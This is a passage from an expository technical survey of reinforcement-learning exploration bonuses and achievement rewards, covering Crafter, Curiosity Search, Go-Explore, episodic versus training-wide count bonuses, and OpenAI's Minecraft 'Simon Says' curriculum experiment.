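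Suppose that an accomplishment earns 1, that the value network correctly predicts the agent's success rate, and that no other rewards matter. The advantages are then as follows:

| Success rate | After a success | After a failure | Average size, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.95 | −0.05 | 0.095 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.500 |
| 95% | +0.05 | −0.95 | 0.095 |
| 99.9% | +0.001 | −0.999 | 0.002 |

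At a success rate of 5%, each success has 19 times the effect it would have at 95%, but successes are also 19 times rarer, so the average size of the signal is the same. The signal is strongest at 50%, where the outcome is most uncertain. A skill therefore contributes more to training as its success rate rises from 5% towards 50%, and less and less as it rises from 95% towards 100%.

Once the agent has mastered a skill with a one-time reward, it can gain little more from that skill except a slightly larger discounted reward for performing it faster.

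The reward becomes available again in every episode, so it also protects skills the agent already has. Neural networks are prone to *forgetting*, where training on one thing damages a skill learned earlier. Suppose the success rate for wood drops from 99.9% to 80%. The value network still predicts a reward of almost 1 at first, so each failure, now one attempt in five, has an advantage close to −1 and produces a strong correction.

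One-time rewards work well only if the value network's input shows which rewards are still available. For example, an agent might collect five pieces of wood in situations that look identical, with a reward of 1 for the first piece and nothing for the rest. If the network can't distinguish the first piece from the others, its best estimate of the reward is 0.2. The advantage is then +0.8 for the first piece and −0.2 for each of the other four, although the agent did the same thing each time. These errors cancel out on average but add noise to training. With a flag showing whether the agent has already collected wood, the network could predict all five rewards correctly.

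Naderi and colleagues recorded how often their agent completed each achievement as training went on. A selection, in percent of episodes:

| Achievement | 1 million steps | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 89.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0 | 20.9 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
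| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Eat a ripe plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

The agent still collected wood in every recorded episode while it learned much harder things. Its rate for collecting saplings fell from 97.4% to 88.4% between 100 million and 1 billion steps, then recovered to 98.3%. Such a recovery would be expected if the returning reward repairs damaged skills. However, the figures come from isolated points in a single training run, so the dip may be due to chance, and the experiment had no comparison agent whose rewards stopped returning.

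### Structured exploration with achievements

In 2023, two research groups used the one-time rule as a source of information. If an agent receives two achievement rewards in the same episode, they must be for different achievements, whereas repeating rewards could both be for the same one, such as collecting wood.

Zhou and Garg built *structured exploration with achievements*, or SEA, on this observation. The method has four stages:

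1. An ordinary agent plays the game, and SEA stores its episodes. In Crafter, this agent trained for 200 million steps and learned 17 achievements.
2. A neural network turns each rewarded event into a list of numbers, using the observations before and after it and the action. Training pushes events from the same episode apart. A clustering algorithm then groups similar events from different episodes, so that each group should correspond to one achievement. SEA treats an event that is far from every group as a new achievement.
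3. SEA works out the prerequisites. If A came before B in almost every episode that contained B, it treats A as a prerequisite of B.
4. A network learns a separate policy for each achievement, with a reward only for reaching that target. A controller chooses targets whose prerequisites the agent has already met, and spends 40% of its choices on looking for new achievements.

To make the network distinguish the events in stage 2, Zhou and Garg maximise the determinant of a table of similarities between them. For two events with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if the network cannot distinguish them and close to 1 if it represents them as entirely different. With more events, the determinant falls to 0 if the network represents any two identically. This makes it a stricter test than the average distance between events, which can stay high even when some of them coincide.

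On Crafter, SEA grouped the 17 known achievements with accuracy that rounds to 100%. Its map of prerequisites differed from the true one in 11 of 272 entries. The main test was four achievements the original agent had not learned: making an iron pickaxe, making an iron sword, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond. SEA reached an average success rate of 49.3% on these and collected diamonds in 4.2% of episodes. The ordinary algorithm stayed at zero after a billion steps, twice SEA's total. Adding an exploration bonus for unfamiliar situations raised its success rate only to 0.15%.

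But Zhou and Garg had changed the game. Their players could not lose health, episodes ended after 100 steps without a new achievement, and players needed better weapons to defeat animals and monsters. The weapon requirement meant that defeating a zombie had prerequisites it does not have in the original game. SEA also needs a lot of experience to become useful. When training was limited to one million steps, it did far worse than plain PPO in Moon and colleagues' comparison.

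### Achievement distillation

Moon and colleagues tested whether the plain PPO agent's network already contained information about what the agent would achieve next. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of each situation. The classifier identified the next achievement out of 22 possibilities correctly in 44.9% of cases, but it typically gave the right answer a probability of only 0.24.

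Their method, *achievement distillation*, trains the network to make this information clearer. It alternates between ordinary PPO training and an extra phase that uses stored episodes:

1. Within an episode, the algorithm makes the representation of a situation and action more similar to that of the next achievement, and makes the representation of a randomly chosen other moment less similar to it.
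2. It then compares two episodes, pairs up the achievements that look alike, and makes their representations more similar. Collecting wood should look much the same to the network in any world.
3. Throughout this phase, penalties keep the policy and the value estimates close to what they were before.

The agent also receives the representation of its most recent achievement as input. This memory is small, since it covers one event rather than the full list of 22 achievements.

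After this training, the classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6%, and the typical probability of the right answer rose to 0.75. The agent also did better on Crafter's benchmark score, which averages success rates and gives extra weight to rare achievements. Plain PPO scored 15.6%. Predicting the next achievement raised the score to 19.0%, adding matching across episodes raised it to 20.4%, and adding the memory raised it to 21.8%. Matching and the memory each added about 1.4 points, roughly as much as scores varied between training runs, so their benefits are less certain than the benefit of predicting the next achievement. The agent collected iron in just over 3% of episodes and found diamonds in some runs, all within one million steps.

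Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and Garg presented SEA as the first algorithm to reach Crafter's hardest achievements, but the plain PPO agent that Naderi and colleagues trained made iron pickaxes in 74.4% of episodes after a billion steps, and its success rate for diamonds was more than three times SEA's. It also had to stay alive, which SEA's agents did not. However, it had the advantage of receiving the game state as symbols instead of an image, and a much faster version of the game made it practical to continue training to 100 billion steps. Specialised methods for discovering achievements are therefore no longer necessary to reach iron tools or diamonds when experience is plentiful. They can still help when it is scarce, since the plain agent had not collected any iron after about a million steps.

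## How long a reward stays switched off

Crafter makes its rewards available again in every episode, but a designer could keep them switched off for longer or use one count for many agents. This choice changes which behaviour earns the most reward, even if the list of accomplishments stays the same.

| Scope | When collecting wood pays | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| One episode | Once in every episode | Doing many different things in one life |
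| The whole of training | Once, or less each time, over all episodes | Moving on to things the agent has rarely or never done |
| A population of agents | When few other agents do it | Behaving differently from the others |

An agent would learn very little if it could earn each reward only once in all of training. It would get one point for its first piece of wood and nothing in the thousands of episodes that followed, and one success is rarely enough to learn a skill. Schemes that track rewards across all of training therefore usually shrink them gradually. A designer can also withdraw a reward once the agent has learned to get the item, as in the Minecraft experiment in the next section.

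### Generalists and specialists in a maze

Stanton and Clune (2016) compared counting within one life with counting across a population in *Curiosity Search*. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which gives each member of the population a *fitness* score and builds the next generation from altered copies of the higher-scoring members.

Their main point of comparison was Novelty Search, which *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) presents as a way to solve problems by ignoring the goal. It scores each individual by how much its behaviour differs from that of the rest of the population and of an archive of earlier individuals. It ignores the goal because getting closer to it can lead into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley's example is a finger trap, where pulling outwards tightens the trap and the way out begins with pushing the fingers together. In their tests, Novelty Search needed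 fewer trials to find robots that could reach the end of a maze than a search that rewarded closeness to the end. It also produced two-legged robots that walked further.

Stanton and Clune expected this method to produce specialists. In a maze where a robot has to swim to go south and climb stairs to go west, a robot that only swims scores well as long as few others swim, so it has no reason to learn to climb. Their method, Curiosity Search, instead compares a robot only with its own past. Swimming counts as new the first time a robot does it, even if every other robot can swim.

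The experiment used simulated wheeled robots in five mazes with coloured doors. A small neural network controlled each robot and had a separate output for opening each of four colours of door. Evolution had to connect each output to the right sensors, so Stanton and Clune treated each colour as a different skill. They divided every maze into tiles and defined fitness as

f = t + d,

where t is the number of different tiles the robot touched and d is the number of doors it opened. Touching a tile again added nothing. The robots also had sensors that showed the direction of unvisited tiles, which gave them a partial record of where they had been. They did not learn during their lives, which lasted 2,500 or 5,000 time steps, so all improvement came from evolution. Each search ran for 2,000 generations of 125 robots, and Stanton and Clune repeated it 25 times.

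The usual version of Novelty Search compares only where robots end up. Its best explorers covered less than half of the maze in four of the five mazes. In a cross-shaped maze they covered just under 40%, about the same as robots from a control method designed to produce specialists. Curiosity Search did significantly better. Under every method, including the control, the population as a whole covered the entire maze, so population coverage alone would not have shown whether the robots were generalists or had each explored only one branch.

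The gap narrowed when Novelty Search compared whole paths instead of end points. A robot that visited several branches then had an unusual path, so the method could reward breadth within a life. Curiosity Search still did better across all the mazes combined, though not in every maze. Selecting for both scores at once worked best. In the cross-shaped maze, these robots explored almost 90%, roughly 15 to 25% more than robots from either method alone, and across the five mazes they covered between 75% and 98%. This is probably because a varied population is less likely to get stuck on one mediocre strategy, while the score for each life still favours generalists.

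Stanton and Clune also checked whether the doors required any skill. Without doors, robots from both methods explored nearly twice as much in most mazes, and the difference between Curiosity Search and path-based Novelty Search almost disappeared. In a separate test, robots from Curiosity Search could open more kinds of door. They learned to open doors just as well when fitness counted only tiles, because they could not reach most tiles without opening doors.

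The advantage of Curiosity Search did not carry over to new mazes. When Stanton and Clune moved the best robots from the cross-shaped maze to the other four, those from Curiosity Search explored no more than those from path-based Novelty Search, and further evolution produced no difference between them. Robots from the specialist control did better than both, perhaps because they drove in straight lines and the new mazes began with straight corridors. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for breadth in a familiar maze than for general ability. It also lacked the prerequisites found in Crafter, since a robot could learn to open the yellow door without first learning to open the red one.

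### Bonuses that shrink over training

In reinforcement learning, a training-wide count usually serves as the basis for an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for trying things the agent has not done or can't yet do reliably. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, write the total reward as

r + α · b(s), with b(s) = 1/√N(s).

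Here r is the game's own reward, α sets the weight of the bonus, and N(s) is the number of times the agent has encountered state s since training began. The first encounter earns a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. The bonus diminishes much more slowly than under the halving rule. It totals about 199 after 10,000 encounters with the same state, while the total under the halving rule never reaches 2.

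The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in an average estimated from N independent observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore roughly reflects how much the agent still has to learn about a state.

In a large game, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so every N(s) would be 1 and the bonus would never fall. Researchers avoid this by counting something simpler, such as the agent's position, or by measuring familiarity without a count. *Random network distillation*, or RND, trains one neural network to predict the output of another network whose random settings never change. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which is small for situations that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones.

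A training-wide bonus for exploring a place can run out before the agent has what it needs there. *Deep Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune's 2018 follow-up, gives the example of a hallway with a locked door at the end and a key somewhere else. An agent that explores the hallway first uses up most of its bonus there. When it later finds the key, it has little incentive to go back, unless the bonus treats the hallway with the key as a new situation. If the bonus resets every episode, the agent gets the same bonus for visiting the hallway and the key in either order. It is then more likely to try both orders and discover that getting the key first lets it open the door.

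### How an agent loses its way back

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, gave the name *detachment* to a related failure. They describe the bonus as something that an agent consumes, and illustrate the problem with an agent that starts every episode between two mazes:

1. By chance the agent enters the west maze. The bonus leads it further in, and it learns to get halfway through.
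2. Random variation in its behaviour then takes it into the east maze, where everything is still new. It explores all of it.
3. Meanwhile its neural network has forgotten how to get through the west maze.
4. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers a full bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the route to it.

The agent would have to learn the first half of the west maze again, with almost no reward along the way. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, similarly attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting. Either one alone would do less harm, because an agent that remembered the route could walk back without a bonus, and one that forgot it could relearn it if the bonus were still there.

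When a one-time reward resets every episode, the agent still earns points for wood and a stone pickaxe on its way to iron, so it keeps an incentive to follow that route. A bonus that diminishes over the whole of training fades for both steps while the agent still needs those skills to reach something new.

Go-Explore deals with detachment by storing an archive of the situations it has reached and how it got there. It picks a promising situation, returns to it, and only then starts to explore. On Montezuma's Revenge, the version without special knowledge of the game averaged 43,763 points, while the best methods with exploration bonuses had averaged around 11,500.

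Such results fit the idea of detachment but don't prove that detachment held the earlier methods back. Go-Explore also addresses *derailment*, in which random actions knock an agent off course before it gets back to a promising place. It could also restore a saved game instead of playing its way back, which gave it an advantage. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later test with a simulated robot arm. An agent with a count-based bonus never put an object on the target shelf, even after a billion frames of training, while Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves with a fiftieth of that experience. But the evidence pointed to derailment rather than detachment, because the count-based agent never learned to grasp the object reliably.

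### Deep Curiosity Search on Atari games

In the 2018 paper, Stanton and Clune applied the per-life count to reinforcement learning. They divided the screen of each Atari game into tiles, typically 16 by 16 pixels, with a separate grid for every room. The agent earned a bonus of 1 the first time it touched a tile. The grid reset only when a new game began, so losing a life during a game did not renew the bonus.

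The bonus came on top of the game's own score, which the algorithm limited to between −1 and 1 at each step. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent received

0.25 × game reward + 0.75 × exploration bonus,

while in the other games both parts had equal weight. The table compares median scores with published results for A3C, an algorithm without an exploration bonus, and for a method with a training-wide count-based bonus. Some of the published figures are readings from training curves.

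| Game | No bonus | Training-wide bonus | Per-game bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 53 | 3,705 | 3,500 |
| Amidar | 283 | about 900 | 1,404 |
| Freeway | 0 | 31 | 33 |
| Gravitar | 269 | 859 | 881 |
| Tutankham | 156 | about 190 | 256 |
| Seaquest | 2,300 | about 2,500 | 3,443 |
| Alien | 518 | about 1,700 | 2,705 |
| Kangaroo | 94 | about 7,900 | 2,837 |
| Private Eye | 206 | 15,806 | 1,105 |
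| Venture | 23 | 1,356 | 12 |
| Pitfall | −78 | 0 | −186 |
| Wizard of Wor | 17,244 | about 2,500 | 2,134 |

The per-game bonus roughly matched the training-wide one in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. It did better in several other games, but much worse in Kangaroo, Private Eye and Venture. In Wizard of Wor, the algorithm without a bonus scored about eight times as much. These comparisons are rough because the agents with the per-game bonus trained on 640 million frames, compared with 500 million for the training-wide bonus and 200 million for A3C. Stanton and Clune's agents also had help from a map of visited tiles, based on positions read from the game's memory.

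Seaquest provides better evidence because Stanton and Clune trained their own agents without the bonus for as long as those with it. The median score was 1,791 without the bonus and 3,443 with it, even though the game takes place on a single screen and an agent can touch nearly every tile within 700 frames. Stanton and Clune suggest that visiting the whole screen taught the agents to move around well, which then helped them dodge enemies and come up for air. They did not test this explanation, but they found that agents with the map and no bonus did significantly worse in both Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge.

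A per-game bonus rewards an agent for revisiting every dead end in every game, even those it has found empty in many earlier games. If the game is short, this may leave too little time for anything else. Stanton and Clune point out that the game's own rewards can outweigh the bonus for a dead end. They also suggest reducing the bonus towards the end of training, or using the experience gathered with the bonus to train a second agent on the game score alone.

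Part of this repetition is intended if a researcher wants a versatile agent. Drinking water is one of the listed achievements in Crafter, so the agent is meant to do it in every episode. More of the repetition is wasted when the scheme rewards visits to places, because most places aren't useful in themselves.

### When each scope works

Henaff and colleagues studied why exploration bonuses with different scopes succeed in different games. In their main test, an agent had to cross a series of rooms to reach a goal, which gave the only reward. Touching the lava walls ended the episode. Agents without a bonus scored close to zero.

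Both bonuses counted the agent's positions. The training-wide one was 1/√N, while the per-episode one was a one-time reward for each new position. Henaff and colleagues varied the number of different maps, from which the game picked one at random for each episode:

| Number of maps | Training-wide bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
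| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| No map repeated | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The figures are average rewards over five training runs. With a single map, the training-wide bonus works because the agent gradually uses up the bonus everywhere except near the goal. With many maps, the goal may lie at a position that the agent has visited hundreds of times in other maps, where it was ordinary floor, so little bonus remains there. The per-episode bonus rewards each position again in every new episode. Henaff and colleagues also tried a per-episode bonus that shrank as 1/√N instead of stopping after the first visit, and that version did worse.

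A per-episode bonus can leave an agent repeating the same choice in every episode. Suppose only one of ten corridors leads to a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one. Each corridor earns the same per-episode bonus, so an agent that settles on one has a one in ten chance of having picked the right one. A training-wide bonus shrinks with repeated visits to the same corridor, so the agent tries another. In a fixed maze of corridors and rooms, agents earned 0.96 on average with the training-wide bonus and 0.10 with the per-episode bonus, though results varied widely between runs.

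The choice also depends on what the scheme counts. When the bonus was for new on-screen messages, such as the one announcing an open door, instead of new positions, the training-wide version earned 0.99, even though no map repeated, and the per-episode version earned 0.59. An open door is a sign of progress in every map, whereas the value of a particular position changes from map to map. Henaff and colleagues therefore recommend a training-wide bonus when the same things are valuable in every episode, and a per-episode bonus when what is valuable changes between episodes.

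By this reasoning, a training-wide bonus should help an agent discover Crafter's achievements, since collecting iron is useful in every world. But the experiments measured whether the agent reached a single goal, which it can still do after it stops repeating whatever it tried along the way. An agent that should be able to complete all 22 achievements has to keep practicing each one, so it also needs a lasting reward for each.

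### Why multiplying the bonuses helps

Designers often don't know in advance how much the episodes will have in common, so Henaff and colleagues multiplied the two bonuses. A position earns 1/√N on the first visit in an episode and nothing on later visits in that episode. For example, if the agent has visited a position 99 times in earlier episodes, N is 100 on its next visit, which earns 0.1.

This combination earned 0.83 in the rooms with no repeated maps, 0.91 in the corridors and 0.97 in the rooms with messages. It worked in all three settings, while each single bonus failed or was unreliable in at least one.

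Adding the training-wide and per-episode bonuses works less well than multiplying them. The training-wide bonus shrinks as training continues, but the per-episode bonus returns to full size each episode, so the sum eventually becomes almost entirely the per-episode bonus. In a product, the training-wide bonus still determines which places earn more than others, even when it is small.

Henaff and colleagues confirmed this on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. They used E3B, a per-episode bonus that needs no exact counts and shrinks the more a situation resembles earlier ones in the same episode. Multiplying E3B by a training-wide bonus such as RND improved the median result significantly, but adding the two bonuses together made no meaningful difference.

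In more complex settings, the product was a safe choice but not always the best. In photorealistic houses that changed every episode, it did better than a training-wide bonus but worse than E3B alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the map never changes, it nearly matched RND, while E3B alone did poorly. Stanton and Clune had success in the same game, but their agents had exact positions and a map of visited tiles, whereas E3B has to learn which parts of the image matter. Henaff and colleagues expect agents in Minecraft to need both scopes but leave open how best to combine them.

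### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work qualifies the case for per-episode bonuses. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that they matter more than training-wide bonuses in MiniGrid, a set of small mazes that change between episodes. But *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) points out that bonuses based on similarity to earlier situations tend to be high for random or uninformative events until the agent has gathered varied experience. An example is static on a television screen, which never looks the same twice.

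*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a bonus which never fades may, like a badly designed shaping reward, lead the agent away from the best policy for the original task. A per-episode bonus never fades, which is a defect if the bonus is only meant to help the agent find a goal, but not if the designer wants the agent to do many things for their own sake.

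Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested how the effect of a bonus depends on an agent's memory. In one of their games, the agent has to follow an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further each time. They trained agents with five kinds of memory, and some with none, under several reward schemes. The table shows success rates in percent, without a bonus and then with E3B:

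| Memory | Reward only for finishing | Added reward for progress | Added reward for re-entering known tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 → 0 | 5 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| GRU | 14 → 18 | 31 → 18 | 3 → 18 |
| LSTM | 14 → 17 | 26 → 18 | 6 → 18 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 → 34 | 44 → 31 | 2 → 34 |
| RetNet | 16 → 56 | 75 → 61 | 7 → 55 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 → 63 | 67 → 65 | 2 → 62 |

When the agent was rewarded only for finishing, the bonus more than tripled the success rate of the two best memory designs but hardly helped GRU and LSTM, two older recurrent networks. Agents without memory did worse with the bonus. Exploring the grid is useful here only if the agent can remember where the path was.

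When the game already rewarded each bit of progress along the path, the bonus lowered the success rate in most cases. Rewarding achievements that have prerequisites also rewards progress, so a per-episode bonus for new places might interfere in the same way. This is only an analogy, because the path game has one route and one goal.

The last column shows the effect of a small repeating reward. An agent could earn at most 0.1 per episode by walking back and forth over familiar tiles, compared with 1 for finishing, so the best policy did not change. Yet agents with memory finished in only 2 to 7% of episodes, because they found the small reward long before the large one. Adding the E3B bonus, which rewards reaching new places, raised that rate to about what it was when the game rewarded only finishing.

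In one of the other two games, a maze where the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it until a junction, the bonus raised three memory designs from chance to success rates of around 90% or more. In the other, which showed every agent the same kind of sequence on a fixed schedule and left nothing to explore, the bonus made practically no difference.

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) tested a per-episode count bonus on agents that learn a series of tasks and later return to earlier ones. It did not always help. The paper suggests this may be because the bonus helps an agent find more ways to do the current task but also favours exploratory behaviour that is less useful when the agent returns to that task.

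### Rewards that recover after a pause

A scheme can restore a reward within the same episode, after the agent has left it alone for some time. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes an early example from 1990, in which Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent received a bonus that grew with the time since its last visit to a state. The bonus gave the agent a reason to check whether states it had already visited had changed.

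Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that letting the bonus return over time would solve detachment. A returning bonus makes a forgotten route attractive again but does not stop the network from forgetting. The agent could go back to the west maze, forget the east maze while it was there, and then repeat the cycle. Stanton and Clune add that choosing which places should become interesting again, and when, is difficult and depends on the game.

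Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, used recovering rewards for a different purpose. They wanted strong agents to leave some resources for weaker ones. Their method multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on how much the agent has collected in the last W rounds. One version of the factor is

e^(−I/τ),

where I is the agent's total reward over those rounds and τ sets how quickly the value falls. With τ = 2, an apple is worth 1 to an agent that has collected nothing recently, 0.61 after one recent apple and 0.37 after two. If the agent then collects nothing for W rounds, the value returns to 1. The agent's input includes I, so it can tell how much the next apple is worth.

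Diminishing rewards were tested in two games. In one, agents collected apples on a five-by-five grid, and the stronger agent could move twice as fast as the weaker one. In the other, agents hunted prey. Diminishing rewards left more for the weaker agent, without either agent having to know what the other had collected. A simple cut-off, which reduced the reward to zero once recent takings passed a limit, was easier to adjust than the exponential formula.

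The effect depended on how quickly the apples grew back. The stronger agent took fewer when apples were plentiful, but it still took most of them when they were scarce, because it rarely collected enough in a short time for its reward to fall. Sun and colleagues consider this desirable, since they did not want to force equal shares, but it means the method helps weaker agents least when apples are scarce. The agents also tended to collect fewer apples in total, because a new apple appeared only after an agent had taken the old one.

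These experiments had only one kind of reward in each game, so they did not test breadth. The earlier example with wood, a table and iron shows what a recovering reward might do. Collecting wood takes 10 steps, making a table 100 and collecting iron 400, in an episode of 1,000 steps. If each accomplishment can earn 1 point again 100 steps after its last reward, the best plan is to alternate between wood and tables, which earns 19 points, and never collect iron. If the pause is 500 steps, an agent can earn at most 5 points, and only by completing all three accomplishments. A short pause therefore leads the agent to rotate among easy accomplishments instead of repeating one. The agent has reason to attempt the hard ones as well only if the pause is long compared with the time they take.

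## The Minecraft item-collecting experiment

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI combined a reward that shrinks within each episode with a rule that withdraws the reward over the course of training. They trained agents to fetch any of 107 Minecraft items on command, a task they called "Simon Says". They added the schemes one at a time and counted how many items the agent could get with each version.

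### The Simon Says task

The 107 items range from dirt, which is almost everywhere, to diamond tools, which require a long chain of mining and crafting. An agent can get 24 of them on the surface. The others require materials from underground, such as stone, coal, iron, gold, diamond and redstone, a mineral that players use to build machinery.

The agent sees a small image of the game, its inventory, its health and food, and the name of the item it has to get. It earns a reward of 1 if it gets the item within five minutes, or 1,500 time steps. The agent then starts a new task, with another item to get, in the same world. An episode lasts up to 30 minutes, but it ends early if the agent dies or fails two tasks in a row. The next episode starts in a new world, with a 50% chance that the agent keeps its inventory, because this slightly sped up learning in early tests. Special actions let the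 agent craft items without using the game's menus.

Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded in more than 5% of the tasks where that item was the goal. They chose a low threshold because they wanted the agent to learn as many items as possible rather than collect a few reliably.

| Training method | Items learned | What the agent could get |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, random tasks | 17 | Some surface items, such as dirt, saplings and several wooden tools |
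| Fixed bonus, random tasks | 43 | Almost all surface items, stone tools, a few iron items |
| Withdrawn bonus, random tasks | About 70 | All surface and stone items, most iron and redstone items |
| Withdrawn bonus, one-directional curriculum | 79 | Nearly as much as the last method, but with repeated losses |
| Withdrawn bonus, two-directional curriculum | 82 | All surface and stone items, most iron and redstone items, half the gold items, a few diamond items |

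Without a bonus, the agent stopped improving early. The list of targets had 113 items, including six that later turned out to be impossible to get, so with random tasks each item was the target less than 1% of the time. If an agent happened to make an iron ingot in one task out of 1,000, it would earn a reward for it only about once in 113,000 tasks. The agent also can't tell from an unfamiliar target which of its existing skills might help, so it may act more or less at random.

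### A bonus that halves within the episode

The first addition was a bonus for collecting any item on the list, regardless of which one the task asked for. The Nth collection of an item in an episode earned 0.5^N, so the first earned 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The total bonus for each item therefore always stayed below 1 per episode.

Minecraft players can drop items and pick them up again, so an agent could collect bonuses repeatedly for the same item. Because the bonus halves each time, dropping and retrieving a single log forever would add less than 0.5 to the 0.5 received the first time. But an agent could do this with every item and nearly double its total bonus without getting anything new. Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore gave the bonus only if N was larger than the most of that item the agent had held earlier in the episode.

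For this guard to work, N must be the number the agent holds after collecting the item. If every pickup increased N, a dropped log would count as a second log and earn the bonus again. The rule then works as follows:

| Event | Logs held afterwards | Most held before | Bonus for logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chops a first log | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chops a second log | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Drops both | 0 | 2 | 0 |
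| Picks both up again | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chops a third log | 3 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Turns all three into planks | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Chops another log | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A side effect, shown in the last row, is that an agent that has used up its logs gets no bonus for replacing them until it holds more than three. It still has a reason to chop wood if it needs the wood for the current task or to make an item that still earns a bonus.

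Kanitscheider and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 0.05 before adding it to the task reward, so the first copy of an item earned 0.025. In the earlier example, the agent would receive a reward for an iron ingot 113 times as often as before, although each reward would be a fortieth as large. The number of items learned rose from 17 to 43. The agent learned to mine underground and make stone tools, and occasionally obtained iron ingots and iron shovels.

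### Why the fixed bonus distracted the agent

The agent could earn the fixed bonus again in every episode for every item, including those it had mastered long ago. An agent assigned to find a diamond could spend its five minutes collecting dirt, saplings and wheat seeds instead. Stanton and Clune had already described the drawback of having to explore everything again in every episode. In Simon Says, this drawback was especially serious because each task required only one item.

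This was hard to fix by changing the weight of the bonus. At a weight of 0.05, collecting the first copy of each of the 24 surface items earns 24 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.6. At a weight of 0.5, it earns 6, as much as completing six tasks. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding a diamond when it tries, the expected task reward is only 0.01. A large bonus therefore makes it worthwhile to ignore the task, while a small one gives the agent little encouragement to try anything new. A first iron ingot also earns no more than a first block of dirt.

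The second addition withdrew the bonus for items the agent had learned. The algorithm kept a running average of the agent's success rate for each item, counting only tasks with that item as the goal. The bonus stopped when this average rose above 0.1 and returned if it fell back below.

Once easy items stopped earning a bonus, the best bonus weight in preliminary tests rose from 0.05 to 0.5. The first copy of an item the agent had not yet learned earned 0.25, while dirt and saplings earned nothing unless the task asked for them. The agent learned about 70 items. The comparison is fair even though the weight changed along with the rule, because Kanitscheider and colleagues used the best weight they found for each method.

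At first, the bonus rewards the agent for making an item, such as an iron bucket, whatever the task is. As the agent makes buckets more often, it also succeeds more often when a task asks for one. Once it succeeds in more than 10% of those tasks, the bonus for buckets stops, and making one earns a reward only when it is the target. The agent can then learn to connect the item's name with making it.

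This bonus stays in place until the agent can get the item on request, and it returns if the agent loses that ability, whereas a bonus of 1/√N shrinks with every encounter.

The agent's input included a list of the items that currently earned a bonus, so it didn't have to discover by trial and error when an item stopped earning one. The list didn't show which items the agent had already collected in the current episode, so it had to rely on its inventory and its recurrent network's memory for that.

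### Choosing which item to ask for

The methods so far picked each task at random, which wastes experience. If the agent is ready to learn only one of N tasks, it needs N times as much experience as it would practising that task alone. A *curriculum* reduces this waste by choosing tasks the agent can currently learn.

Many curricula choose tasks with a middling success rate, on the assumption that these are neither too easy nor too hard. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that such a curriculum can keep choosing a task after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. For example, jungle planks are available only to an agent that starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, the success rate for jungle planks can never exceed 20%, however skilled the agent becomes.

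They used *learning progress* instead, which is the recent change in the success rate. For jungle planks, it drops to zero once the agent has learned the task. But the success rate itself is an estimate from a limited number of attempts, so the algorithm needs to compare estimates that are a suitable distance apart in time. If they are too close together, the difference is mostly noise. If they are too far apart, it misses recent changes. The expected squared error is approximately

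2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼μ″²Δt²,

where Δt is the time between the estimates, n is the number of attempts behind each one, σ² is the variance of the result of a single attempt, and μ″ measures how sharply the success curve bends. The first term is the error from noise, and the second is the error from looking too far back. The total is smallest when

Δt = (8σ²/(nμ″²))^(1/4).

With 16 times as many attempts, the best interval is half as long.

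In practice, the algorithm keeps two running averages for each item. The fast one follows the agent's recent results, and the slow one is a smoothed version of the fast one, so it lags behind. If the agent is improving, the fast average is higher. Before comparing them, the algorithm converts each average p to

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)),

which gives more weight to differences between low success rates. An improvement from 0.01% to 5% counts as about 0.32, while one from 95% to 99.99% counts as about 0.006. This reflects the aim of learning many items rather than perfecting a few.

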